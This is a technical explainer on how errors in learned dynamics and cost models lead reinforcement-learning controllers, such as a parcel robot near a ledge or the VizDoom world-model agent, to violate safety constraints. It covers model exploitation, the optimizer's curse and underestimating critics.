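# How errors in learned models cause safety constraint violations

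## Constrained control with an imperfect model

In robotics and reinforcement learning, a learned model is a function, fitted to recorded data, that predicts what will happen when a machine takes a given action. Engineers use such models to plan a robot's movements or train its controller without running the robot, which saves time and avoids damage from crashes. But when the predictions are wrong, a controller can keep to every safety limit in the model and still break those limits on the real machine. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, describes two mechanisms that make ordinary inaccuracy dangerous. Optimization favours actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically (model exploitation), and errors build up as the model predicts further ahead (compounding error).

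### Reward, cost and budget

Our example is a wheeled robot that carries parcels across a loading dock with a ledge along one side. Its *state* s is the set of numbers that describe its situation at one moment, such as position, heading and speed. Its *action* a is the command to the wheels. The *dynamics*, written T(s′ | s, a), give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A *policy* π is the controller's rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents these textbook definitions as parts of a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action.

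A real robot can rarely observe its full state, so its policy must work from the history of its actions and observations, such as camera images or range readings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) treats this as the general case. The simpler case, in which the policy observes the full state, is enough for most of what follows.

Each step also carries two numbers. The *reward* r measures progress at the task, for instance metres gained toward the drop-off point. The *cost* c is a charge for something unsafe: here, 1 for every time step that the robot spends in a painted strip beside the ledge, and 0 everywhere else. A *discount factor* γ, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later steps count for less, so the totals for a policy are

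J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

where E stands for the average over all the randomness in the starting state, the policy and the dynamics. With γ = 0.99, a charge 100 steps ahead weighs about 0.37 times as much as a charge now, and all the weights together add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. That sum is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead count.

A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) combines these totals with a *budget* d, the most expected cumulative cost that the designer allows:

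maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025), a study of robots trained in simulators, uses this form. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) uses it with slightly different letters, and calls a policy *feasible* if it does not violate the constraint.

An agent penalized 100 points for a collision may still choose to collide whenever it expects to gain more than 100 points of reward by doing so. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this standard objection to the simpler approach of subtracting a penalty from the reward to get one number to maximize. Many CMDP algorithms do add a weighted cost to the reward, but they keep adjusting the weight depending on whether the policy is over or under budget, so nobody has to guess the right penalty in advance.

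### What a budget permits

A budget limits the average across episodes, so individual episodes can exceed it. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy example in which one move earns a unit of reward and a unit of damage, and the other stops both from accumulating. If damage may never exceed 5, the best policy makes the damaging move exactly five times and then stops. If damage may not exceed 5 *on average*, the best policy makes the damaging move with probability 5/6 at each turn. This policy averages 5 units of damage, but the probability of six or more damaging moves in a row is (5/6)⁶, so about a third of its episodes exceed 5, some of them by a lot.

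This may be acceptable if the robot only scuffs its paint in the strip, but probably not if it can fall on someone. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write a safety limit, ranging from the average budget, through a cap on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state, to a limit that must hold at every step with probability 1. Without discounting, the probability of ever entering the strip is at most the expected number of steps spent there, so if the expected count is 0.01, the robot enters the strip in at most 1% of runs. But a low probability of entry does not guarantee a low expected count, since a robot that enters in 1% of runs and then stays for 200 steps has an expected count of 2. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) makes the same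 point about collision limits in robotics, where a well-chosen cost can imply a limit on probability, although the two formulations are not equivalent.

Model error can lead to violations of both kinds of limit, but a limit that the robot must never cross is easier to violate. One bad prediction at the wrong moment is enough, whereas an average budget is violated only when the mispredicted costs add up to more than the room left in it.

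### Learning the dynamics

Ma and colleagues observe that a designer who knew T could simulate any sequence of actions and see whether it was safe. But designers usually do not know T and have to estimate it from experience.

A *dynamics model* T̂ is learned from recorded transitions (s, a, r, c, s′), which contain the state, the action, the resulting reward and cost, and the next state. It takes s and a as input and predicts s′. Fitting adjusts its parameters so that its one-step predictions match the recorded next states as closely as possible. Zhu's simplest example is a linear system, s′ = As + Ba + noise, where ordinary least squares estimates the matrices A and B. When the physics is not linear, a neural network replaces the matrices and is fitted on the same principle. The recorded r and c can serve as targets for reward and cost predictors.

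A *world model* is a learned dynamics model, often with such predictors attached, in which an agent plans or trains. *World Models* (2026), another survey, stresses that it needs to reproduce only the aspects of the world that matter for prediction and control. When the input is video, an encoder usually compresses each image into a short vector, and the dynamics model predicts the next vector. To predict more than one step ahead, the agent repeatedly feeds the model's output back in as its next input. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a *rollout*.

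This fitting procedure minimizes average error over the data the robot recorded and gives no extra weight to errors near the ledge. A sensible operator will have kept the robot away from the ledge while recording.

### Planning and training in imagination

Agents use a world model in two main ways. One is to plan with it at run time, usually by *model predictive control* (MPC). At each time step, the controller proposes many action sequences, rolls each one out in the model, adds up the predicted reward and cost, and looks for the sequence with the highest reward that stays within the cost limit. It then executes only the first action, observes where the robot actually ended up, and plans again. Ma and colleagues' planner, a typical case, samples a batch of sequences, keeps the highest-reward ones among those that meet the cost limit, draws a new batch resembling them, and repeats this for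 a fixed number of rounds.

The other way is to train a policy on the model's rollouts, or "in imagination", much as one would train it in a simulator. *LaLa-World* (2026) divides the best-known systems between these two approaches: PlaNet, TD-MPC and MuZero plan with the model at run time (MuZero by tree search), while Dreamer and IRIS train policies on imagined rollouts. In MPC, the model remains part of the agent at run time, according to *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a software platform for this research. A policy trained in imagination may not use the model after training, but Wang and colleagues note that it can retain the model's biases.

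An MPC controller starts every plan from a fresh observation, so an earlier error in predicting the robot's current position does no further harm. Replanning does not, however, correct errors in the model of how the robot brakes. A trained policy also reacts to the robot's real state, but its reactions were fixed during training inside the model.

### Feasible in the model, feasible in reality

Write Ĵ(π) and Ĉ(π) for the reward and cost totals that the world model predicts for a policy. The designer wants to maximize J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, with both quantities judged under the true dynamics, which is how *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the goal. The optimizer cannot compute either of them. What it solves instead is

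maximize Ĵ(π) subject to Ĉ(π) ≤ d.

A policy that passes this test is *feasible in the model*. It is feasible in reality only if C(π) ≤ d, and Ma and colleagues state explicitly that feasibility in the model does not guarantee this. The real robot exceeds its budget exactly when the hidden cost, C(π) − Ĉ(π), is larger than the unused budget, d − Ĉ(π).

The unused budget is often close to zero. On the loading dock, the shortest route runs along the ledge, so a reward-maximizing controller will incur cost up to the limit if doing so makes it any faster. (The average-damage policy in the toy example reached its limit exactly.) Suppose the budget is 5 and the model predicts a cost of 4.9 for the chosen policy. If the model underestimates by 0.2, the true cost is 5.1 and the policy violates the constraint, even though an error that small would look like an excellent fit in most validation reports.

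The gap also appears on physical robots. As and colleagues trained controllers for a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot in hand-built simulators with randomized physical parameters, then ran each policy on the hardware, with five trials for the car and ten for the quadruped. Policies from the standard training method met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the hardware. The simulators were not learned models, and the trials were few, but errors in a learned model can cause the same failure by making a policy's predicted cost lower than its real cost.

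### Violations during learning and after it

When violations occur depends on how the agent collects its data. Ma and colleagues describe the basic recipe for safe model-based reinforcement learning as a loop that optimizes a policy in the current model, runs it in the real environment to collect data, refits the model, and repeats. Early models are poor, so the early policies run in the real environment can be unsafe. In their gridworld test, the plain loop, with no allowance for model error, converged to nearly the same solution as an optimizer that knew the true dynamics, but it had the most violations during training of any variant they tried.

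An algorithm can therefore finish training within a cost limit after breaking it many times. In the same paper, PPO-Lagrangian, which learns no dynamics model, trained a simulated running robot under a speed-related cost limit of 152. Its final cost was 150.7, but it broke the limit in 108 of roughly 1,000 training episodes. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) compares methods using separate columns for safety during training and safety of the final policy. The two aims can conflict. According to *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), safer training means more cautious exploration, which may never discover the route that is both faster and safer.

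An agent can avoid violations during learning if it learns only from old recordings. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, build a world model of a car-racing game from recorded drives and let a person drive inside it, even onto the grass or into other cars. No car in the original game enters an unsafe state while the system learns. As they acknowledge, unsafe states can still occur at deployment. If an agent keeps learning as it acts, a violation produces data that can correct the model on the next round, but when all the learning happens before deployment, the violation may be the first evidence that the model was wrong.

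### Four faults at the ledge

Suppose something does go wrong on the loading dock. Four quite different faults could be responsible.

The dynamics model may be wrong. For example, if it was trained on data from dry concrete and the dock is wet, the robot might need 60 centimetres to stop when the model predicts 30. A path planned to end just outside the painted strip would then end inside it.

The cost predictor can also be wrong even when the model predicts the path perfectly, including several seconds in the strip. If the predictor has had few training examples from beside the ledge, it might output a cost of 0.1 per step where the true cost is 1.

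The cost function may omit a hazard. If it assigns a cost only to the strip, then when the robot hits a parked forklift, both the predicted and true costs of the collision are zero, and the robot stays within its cost budget. Better prediction would not help, because the CMDP itself leaves out the harm. Systems that learn their objective from human feedback are vulnerable to the same problem if the feedback never covers the hazard.

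Finally, the optimizer may have failed to meet the limit even in the model. For example, a robot boxed into a corner may have no candidate plan within the limit, so the planner takes the least bad one. Ma and colleagues' planner is designed to do this. When too few of its sampled sequences satisfy the limit, it keeps those with the lowest predicted cost, which may still be too high. In that case, the model correctly predicted the violation, but the controller executed the plan anyway.

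Comparing the predicted cost Ĉ(π) and the true cost C(π) with the limit d helps distinguish these four failures. An optimizer failure is visible before the robot moves, because Ĉ(π) > d. An unspecified hazard can cause harm even when both costs are below d. Wrong dynamics and a wrong cost predictor both result in Ĉ(π) ≤ d < C(π). Only these two of the four are errors in the learned model.

Wang and colleagues also count errors in estimating the current state and errors in execution, such as brakes that respond late to a sound plan. They attribute each failure to the earliest safety-relevant error, and warn that a collision alone is not enough to identify it, so an investigator needs the intermediate records. One check is to run the cost predictor on the states the robot actually visited. If its predictions are too low even there, the cost predictor is at fault; if they are correct, the error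 is more likely to be in the dynamics model. Both can be wrong at once, since during planning the cost predictor receives only the states that the dynamics model supplies.

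## How optimization seeks out a model's errors

A robot can enter the painted strip even when its model is right on average. The planner acts on the model's prediction for a single plan, which it chose because that prediction looked good. Random errors and a choice among many candidates are therefore enough to cause model exploitation.

### A hundred unsafe plans

Suppose every plan available to the robot has a true expected cost of 30, and the budget is 25. All the plans are unsafe, so the robot should stay where it is. The model predicts each plan's cost with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. An engineer who compared predicted and true costs over many randomly chosen plans would find no bias.

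A plan passes the budget check if its predicted cost is 25 or lower, so the model has to underestimate the cost by at least one standard deviation, which happens for about 16% of plans. The probability that at least one of n plans passes is 1 − 0.841ⁿ, which is 82% for ten plans. For a hundred plans, the chance that the model correctly rejects them all is about 3 in 100 million.

| Plans considered | Chance that at least one passes | Average of the lowest predicted cost | True cost |
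|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 30.0 | 30 |
| 10 | 82% | 22.3 | 30 |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 17.5 | 30 |

Scoring more plans can cancel the benefit of a more accurate model. Halving the standard deviation to 2.5 cuts the chance for ten plans to 21%, but the chance rises to 90% for a hundred plans, and a sampling planner can easily score that many at every time step.

The unsafe plans that the planner accepts have an average predicted cost of 22.4, so they are typically under the budget with some room to spare. Nothing in the planner's log would distinguish them from safe plans.

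### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler described the same effect in a 2006 paper on how organizations choose between options by estimated value, and called it the *optimizer's curse*. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, credits them with the name. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of their theorem for values, and the same proof works for costs.

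Let the planner choose the plan with the lowest predicted cost, and compare it with the plan that is truly cheapest. The chosen plan's predicted cost is no higher than the cheapest plan's, or the planner would not have chosen it. Its true cost is no lower, by definition. Therefore

C(chosen) − Ĉ(chosen) ≥ C(cheapest) − Ĉ(cheapest).

If the model is unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the hidden cost of the chosen plan averages at least zero. In practice, that average is positive whenever the errors can change which plan is chosen.

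When options have equal true values and independent normal errors, Smith and Winkler's average disappointment, the amount by which the chosen option falls short of its estimate, is 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. It then grows slowly, to about 2.5 with a hundred. Equal options are the worst case, because errors rarely change the choice when one option is clearly better. But disappointment shrinks more slowly than the 2006 paper reported as the true values move apart. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker picks the best one 73% of the time. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction raises the average disappointment in that case from 0.22 standard deviations to 0.54.

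Their Bayesian remedy is to pull each estimate towards what was plausible beforehand, more strongly when the estimate is noisy, and then choose using the adjusted estimates. Someone who already knew that plans of this kind cost about 30 would treat a prediction of 22 as luck. This removes the curse entirely if the probabilities are right, but Ben-Haim asks where those probabilities come from. That is hard to answer for a robot with almost no data from beside the ledge.

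The independence assumption also matters. If all the errors in the loading-dock example were identical, either every plan would pass or none would, and the chance of a violation would stay at 16% however many plans the robot considered. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two plans' errors, the chance is about 54% for ten plans and 84% for a hundred. Errors in real models fall somewhere between identical and independent. If the floor is wetter than in the training data, every braking prediction is wrong in the same direction, and choosing between plans adds less to the error. But if the shared error makes the predictions too low, the unsafe plans all pass together.

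### Why a cost limit makes it worse

Real candidate lists also contain safe plans. Whether the planner picks one of these or an unsafe plan that looks safe because of a model error depends on the criterion it uses to choose.

Now the robot has ten slow plans that keep well back from the ledge, each with a true cost of 20, and ten fast plans that run along it, each with a true cost of 30. The budget is still 25 and the errors are still independent. Each slow plan passes 84% of the time and each fast plan 16%. A planner for a CMDP takes the passing plan with the highest reward. The fast plans all earn more than the slow ones, so it takes a fast plan whenever at least one passes, which happens 82% of the time, the same as if there were no slow plans. A planner that picked at random among the passing plans would choose a fast one about 15% of the time, and one that picked the plan with the lowest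 predicted cost would do so about 1% of the time.

Small errors matter too, because reward pushes the planner toward plans with costs near the limit. A fast plan with a true cost of 26 passes if the model underestimates its cost by at least 1, which happens 42% of the time with these errors. If the designer subtracted cost from reward instead, an underestimate of 1 would raise the plan's score by only 1, which often wouldn't change the planner's choice.

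*The Satisficer's Curse* (Marks, 2013) describes the counterpart in investment decisions, where a buyer accepts any prospect whose estimated value exceeds a threshold. On average, the accepted prospects are worth less than estimated, even though the buyer never ranked them. A cost budget is the same kind of test, except that it accepts plans whose estimated cost is below a threshold. So a designer can't avoid the problem by having the planner accept the first plan within budget instead of searching for the best one.

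### Early accounts in robotics

Robotics researchers had run into this problem by the mid-1990s. *Exploiting Model Uncertainty Estimates for Safe Dynamic Control Learning* (Schneider, 1996) describes a simulation of a cart with a pole balanced on it. The task was to move the cart to a target as quickly as possible without dropping the pole, even during learning. Schneider fitted a model to 50 data points from a cautious controller, and a planner then used the model to compute the best action for each point on a grid of states.

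When the planner assumed that the model was correct, it could bring the cart in safely from 12 units away, but it crashed from further out. The best path in the model took the pole to angles and speeds far from anything in the data. Schneider then had the planner use the model's estimate of its uncertainty. Where data were scarce, the predicted next state became a wide spread of possibilities, and any part of the spread outside the permitted range counted as a dropped pole. Starting 17 units away, where the first planner had failed, this one never dropped the pole. Over three trials, its plans became less cautious as new data came in, and its task cost (a measure of slowness and effort that excludes the penalty for a drop) fell from 12,393 to 6,270. This was a single simulated task, but it shows how a plan can look safe in a model while passing through a region without data.

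Schneider also noted that a model's error at one time step closely resembles its error at the next. Correlation within a plan, as opposed to between plans, makes the plan's total error larger. Twenty-five independent errors of typical size 1 partly cancel and give a total of about 5, but 25 identical errors of size 1 add up to 25.

A year later, Atkeson described the mechanism in *Nonparametric Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*: "the planning process seeks out modeling error that reduces apparent cost." He tested planners on a physical robot arm that had to swing up a pendulum and balance it after watching a person do so. A planner that had to follow the learned model exactly did not work at all. Atkeson's alternative allowed the plan to deviate from the model but penalized the deviations. With no penalty, the model had no influence and learning failed, and with too high a penalty, planning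 failed. A wide range in between worked, and the arm succeeded on its third attempt. The exact planner had trouble both because it exploited model errors and because rollouts in a poor model tended to become numerically unstable.

### Following the model's gradient

A second reason planners magnify model error, according to Atkeson, is that some of them use the model's derivatives. A sampling planner scores only the plans it draws, so it can exploit only the errors that happen to affect those plans. Finding these errors is somewhat easier because each new batch resembles the best plans from the last, and neighbouring plans often share an error. A gradient-based planner repeatedly calculates which small change to the plan would lower the predicted cost fastest and makes that change.

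Write h for the hidden cost, C − Ĉ. Then Ĉ = C − h, and the gradients obey

∇Ĉ = ∇C − ∇h.

An optimization step can lower the predicted cost by lowering the true cost or by increasing the amount by which the model underestimates it, and the calculation doesn't distinguish between the two. Where the model's error changes steeply, the second effect dominates. An error of the form 0.1 sin(100x) never exceeds 0.1, so it would barely affect a validation score, but its slope reaches 10. Fitting a model to observed next states limits the size of its errors but does little to limit their slope.

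In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) compared the two approaches for training policies on simulated bodies such as a swimmer and a running robot. They used the same basic loop as Ma and colleagues, with a neural network as the model and a few thousand steps of real data per round. The standard version differentiated through the model along the whole rollout. The alternative, trust-region policy optimization (TRPO), updated the policy using the scores of sampled rollouts, without using the model's derivatives. With a single model, TRPO learned more stably and reached better policies. Part of that gain probably came from avoiding the numerical problems that long chains of derivatives cause, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of exploitation alone.

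TRPO's policies still exploited the model. They led the robot into states it had rarely visited, where the model had little data and its errors happened to favour them. In the swimmer task, predicted performance rose at the end of each round of policy optimization while real performance fell. Kurutach and colleagues stress that testing on held-out data, the usual guard against overfitting, is not enough here. The held-out data come from the same states as the training data, not from the new states the policy reaches.

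They had more success with several networks, trained on the same data from different starting weights. At each imagined step they picked one network at random to make the prediction, so a policy could not rely on the mistakes of any single one. Results improved as the number of networks rose from one to 5, 10 and 20. Averaging the networks' predictions worked less well, and the policy still overfitted on the running robot. None of these tasks had a cost budget, so the experiments show only that optimization can inflate predicted reward. It takes a further inference, though a small one, to conclude that optimization can also make predicted cost too low.

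### The VizDoom agent

The best-known case of exploitation comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's 2018 paper *World Models*, which trained an agent's controller without gradients. The agent plays a scenario in VizDoom, a research version of the video game Doom, in which it must dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

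Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random play. An encoder compressed each frame into 64 numbers, and a second network predicted the next 64 and whether the agent would die. A small controller, with 1,088 parameters, then trained entirely inside the second network's simulation of the game, or "dream". Its optimizer, CMA-ES, tested batches of slightly different controllers and shifted towards those that survived longest.

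In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some episodes. If a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving in a certain way, which no movement does in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that such tricks were easier to find because the controller also received the second network's internal memory as an input. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes an agent in a learned world as optimizing "against the quirks of a neural network".

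Their countermeasure was to make the dream less predictable. A setting called *temperature* controls how much randomness goes into each imagined step, and they trained a controller at each of five temperatures:

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
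| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

An agent that acts at random scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers trained in the two lowest-temperature dreams did no better there than random play, even though they survived almost to the end in the dreams. At a temperature of 1.15, the dream was harder than the game, and the real score was higher than the dream score. At 1.30, the dream was so hard that the controller learned less, though its results also varied less from episode to episode. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by playing the real game. Failed episodes did no harm in the game, but they would beside a real ledge.

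Both 2018 studies used networks that are small by present standards, so their scores are not a guide to current world models, but the problem has persisted. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an imagined plan that gets through a maze in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall, and it also locates the danger where training data are thin. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ibarz, Tan and colleagues, 2020) mentions planners exploiting model errors on robots that work from camera images. Roboticists who train robots in hand-built simulators know a closely related problem as simulation optimization bias.

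Researchers were slow to settle on a name for this problem. Kurutach and colleagues still used an older term, *model bias*, which is confusing because optimization can also exploit the errors of an unbiased model. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) credits the term "model exploitation" to Ha and Schmidhuber and to a 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues. It formally defines exploitation as a case where one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in reality.

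### Telling exploitation from ordinary error

A plan's true cost can differ from its predicted cost even when the optimizer has not exploited the model's errors. On the wet dock, the model underestimates the braking distance for every plan, including plans that nobody optimized. *What causes post-decision disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) makes the same distinction in decision analysis, between systematic bias in the estimates and bias from selecting the highest-ranked option.

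When a policy exploits a model's errors, the gap between predicted and true performance widens as optimization proceeds. An engineer can check for this by freezing the model, saving the policy at regular intervals during training, and running each saved version in the real environment or in a simulator accurate enough to stand in for it. The engineer then plots predicted minus true reward, or true minus predicted cost, since the dangerous error for cost is an underestimate. In the hundred-plan example, a planner that kept the plan with the lowest predicted cost would underestimate the cost by 0 with one plan, 7.7 with ten and 12.5 with a hundred, while the true cost stayed at 30. The swimmer experiment shows exploitation by this test, since predicted and real performance moved in opposite directions within a single round.

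The better evidence of exploitation in Ha and Schmidhuber's VizDoom experiment is the agent that learned to put out fireballs in the dream, the game as simulated by the learned model, though the paper gives no separate scores for it. The most quoted numbers, from a dream run at a temperature of 0.1, arguably don't show exploitation. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that the monsters in that dream failed to shoot no matter what the agent did. A random agent would have survived there too, so the gap of nearly 1,900 steps between the dream and real scores was probably there before any optimization began. It still reflects a large modelling error and is a good reason not to trust a dream score.

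Bhamidipaty and colleagues similarly stretch the term by including a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian trapped underneath it because its model did not represent the person. Without evidence that optimization steered the car towards this gap in its model, the case looks like ordinary error.

The gap can widen even without selection for the model's mistakes, because a policy usually moves away from the training data as it improves, and the model is less accurate there. One control is to compare the optimized plans with unselected plans that go equally far from the data. If the model overestimates the unselected plans' costs about as often as it underestimates them, but almost always underestimates the optimized plans' costs, selection is the likely cause.

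A less demanding check is to score the chosen plan again with a second model. But two models trained on the same recordings tend to be wrong in the same places, so a plan may pass both because of an error they share. If the second model's errors were independent of the first's, an unsafe plan that passed the first would pass the second only 16% of the time.

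## Why learned cost functions read low in unfamiliar states

A cost predictor learned from recorded steps can assign the wrong cost to a path even when the path itself is predicted correctly. The predicted cost tends to be too low near hazards that the recordings barely cover, even before a planner searches for plans with low predicted cost.

### A strip at the edge of the data

On a straight line across the loading dock, the painted strip starts at 5 metres, so the true cost is 0 before that point and 1 beyond it. If the operator never drove past 4.9 metres while recording, every recorded cost is 0, and a predictor that outputs 0 everywhere fits the data perfectly. A predictor that jumps to 1 at 5 metres fits just as well, but nothing in the recordings favours it. With the first predictor, a plan that spends 20 steps in the strip has a predicted cost of 0 and a true cost of 20.

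Now suppose the robot strayed 2.5 centimetres into the strip, and the recordings evenly cover every position up to that point. About 0.5% of the steps carry a cost, so a predictor that always outputs 0 is 99.5% accurate. Least-squares fitting does better, but a smooth function turns the sharp boundary into a slope. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023), which adds a cost predictor to a world model for video games, describes a similar effect in which the predictor spreads its uncertainty about a violation over several consecutive states.

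A simple version of such a predictor outputs 0 up to some point, then rises by 2 per metre to a maximum of 1. If the data reach w metres into the strip, the best least-squares fit starts to rise √w − w metres before the strip. For w = 0.025, that is 13 centimetres. The prediction is 0.27 at the edge of the strip and 0.32 at the furthest recorded point, where the true cost is 1. The predictor is too low inside the strip and too high just outside it, and these errors cancel exactly over the whole dataset, so an engineer who checked only its average bias would find none.

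Further into the strip, the predictor has to extrapolate. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers continue their last linear trend, while other networks can settle on a constant. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found across eight image and text datasets that as inputs became less familiar, predictions moved towards the constant that would give the lowest average training loss if the network ignored its input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals in the later layers, so the network's fixed bias terms determined the output. For a cost predictor fitted by least squares, the constant would be the average recorded cost, here 0.005.

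| Training data | Predicted cost 2.5 cm into the strip | 30 cm in, if the trend continues | 30 cm in, if the output returns to the constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violations | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% violations | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.005 |
| 0.5% violations, weighted to count for half | 0.98 | 1 | 0.5 |

The true cost is 1 in every case. *Exactness at Inference* describes the constant as in some ways more dangerous than a runaway trend, because a plausible value arouses less suspicion. However, Kang and colleagues didn't test safety costs, and they found exceptions, including inputs altered to fool the network. We don't yet know how closely real cost predictors follow this pattern.

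### How a cost critic spreads the error

Some of a plan's cost may arrive after the rollout ends. Many agents estimate it with a *cost critic*, a network that predicts the discounted cost still to come after action a in state s, written Q(s, a). The critic usually learns from single steps, using the target

c + γQ(s′, a′),

which is the cost of the current step plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next one. An estimate that is too low in one state therefore becomes a training target for the states that lead to it.

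Suppose the true remaining cost at the edge of the strip is 20, but the critic estimates it as 4. Ten steps earlier, with γ = 0.99 and no cost on the way, the critic will learn a value of about 3.6 instead of 18.1. With a budget of 5, the whole approach to the strip looks acceptable.

When an agent is over budget, the algorithm shifts its policy towards actions with low estimated cost. These tend to be actions whose cost the critic underestimates, an effect called the optimizer's curse, and the resulting bias feeds into the next round of training. If every target were 0.05 too low, the critic's estimates could end up 5 too low over an effective horizon of 100 steps, an error as large as the entire budget.

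*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the critic's cost estimates in two standard algorithms, CPO and PID Lagrangian, with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. The estimates were consistently too low during training. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found severe underestimation and frequent constraint violations in SAC-Lag, an algorithm that reuses data from earlier policies. None of these algorithms plans with a learned dynamics model, so a critic can underestimate cost even when no error in a predicted path contributes.

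To counter low estimates, Wu and colleagues train several critics and add a multiple of the critics' disagreement to their average estimate. Without that margin, the agent violated its limit much more often, and on two tasks it never learned a policy that met the limit. But on a task where costs were sparse, even the raised estimate wasn't above the true cost early in training. Critics trained on hardly any violations can all give estimates near zero, and then their disagreement adds almost nothing. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) addresses the problem more directly by training the critic to keep its average estimate for unsafe and unfamiliar actions above a chosen threshold.

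Gao and colleagues instead store unsafe states from recent runs and add cost to any state that resembles them. This brought the bias close to zero and reduced violations. Adding the same constant to every estimate worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. But the stored states can only cover hazards that the agent has already met or that someone has recorded for it.

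### Optimism about reward and about cost

An overestimated reward and an underestimated cost both make a plan look better than it is, but their consequences differ. If a model overestimates every plan's reward by 30%, the planner still picks the same plan, because the order hasn't changed. Underestimating every plan's cost by 30% also preserves the order, but a budget of 25 then admits plans with a true cost of up to 35.7. Wu and colleagues explain that reward estimates only need to be in the right order, while the algorithm compares cost with an absolute threshold. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) makes the same argument about learning from fixed datasets.

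Optimism about reward can be useful during learning, because an agent that overrates an untried route will try it, record a disappointing reward and correct its estimate, losing only some time. An agent that underrates a route's danger also corrects its estimate by trying the route, but it has to commit the violation first. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li and Kooij (2026) therefore have their agent explore optimistically for reward within a bound on training cost, and estimate cost conservatively.

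Real cost measurements can correct some of these errors. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) train teams of agents inside a world model but use real episodes to adjust the weight on cost. The weight can therefore eventually compensate for a predictor that underestimates every cost by the same factor. The correction fails if the predicted costs do not distinguish an unsafe action from safe ones. In their one-step example of this failure, the weight grows without limit while the policy stays unsafe.

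Their experiments also suggest that the cost predictor isn't responsible for every underestimate. Imagined cost was lower than real cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third in two of the settings they report. In one of these, a StarCraft battle between two teams of eight, the cost predictor's average bias on recorded data was under 1% of the real cost, and the errors in the predicted states were in a direction that could explain the gap. That small bias is weak evidence about unfamiliar states, since the recordings came from places the agents had already visited. An average bias near zero can also hide a large underestimate at the hazard itself, as in the ledge example.

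### Safer recordings contain fewer violations

Training a cost predictor requires examples of what the robot must avoid, but careful operators produce few of them. At a violation rate of 0.5%, 2,000 recorded steps contain about ten unsafe ones. An operator who violates the constraint a hundredth as often would take about 200,000 steps to produce ten, and those would probably come from the edge of the hazard.

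Even when a robot explores without avoiding hazards, its learned cost function can miss most hazardous states at first. In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) trained a cost classifier for a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where every step too close to a wall incurs a cost of 1. After 30,000 random steps, the classifier identified only 20–30% of the hazardous states. It took about 500,000 training steps to become competent. A physical robot would spend much of that training too close to walls.

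Examples of a hazard can become scarce again after training has gone well, because the policy learns to avoid the hazard and new recordings contain less of it. If the system also discards old data, the predictor may lose what it had learned about the hazard. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents returned to dangerous states after forgetting them.

### Rebalancing the data and staging failures

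The simplest way to handle rare violations is to give them more weight in training. Gorbov and colleagues train their classifier on equal numbers of safe and unsafe states, and *SafeDreamer* (2023) weights unsafe steps more heavily in the cost model's loss. In the ledge example, weighting the violations to make up half of the loss raises the prediction at the last recorded point from 0.32 to 0.98. It also makes the model more cautious, with the predicted cost starting to rise 47 centimetres before the strip instead of 13.

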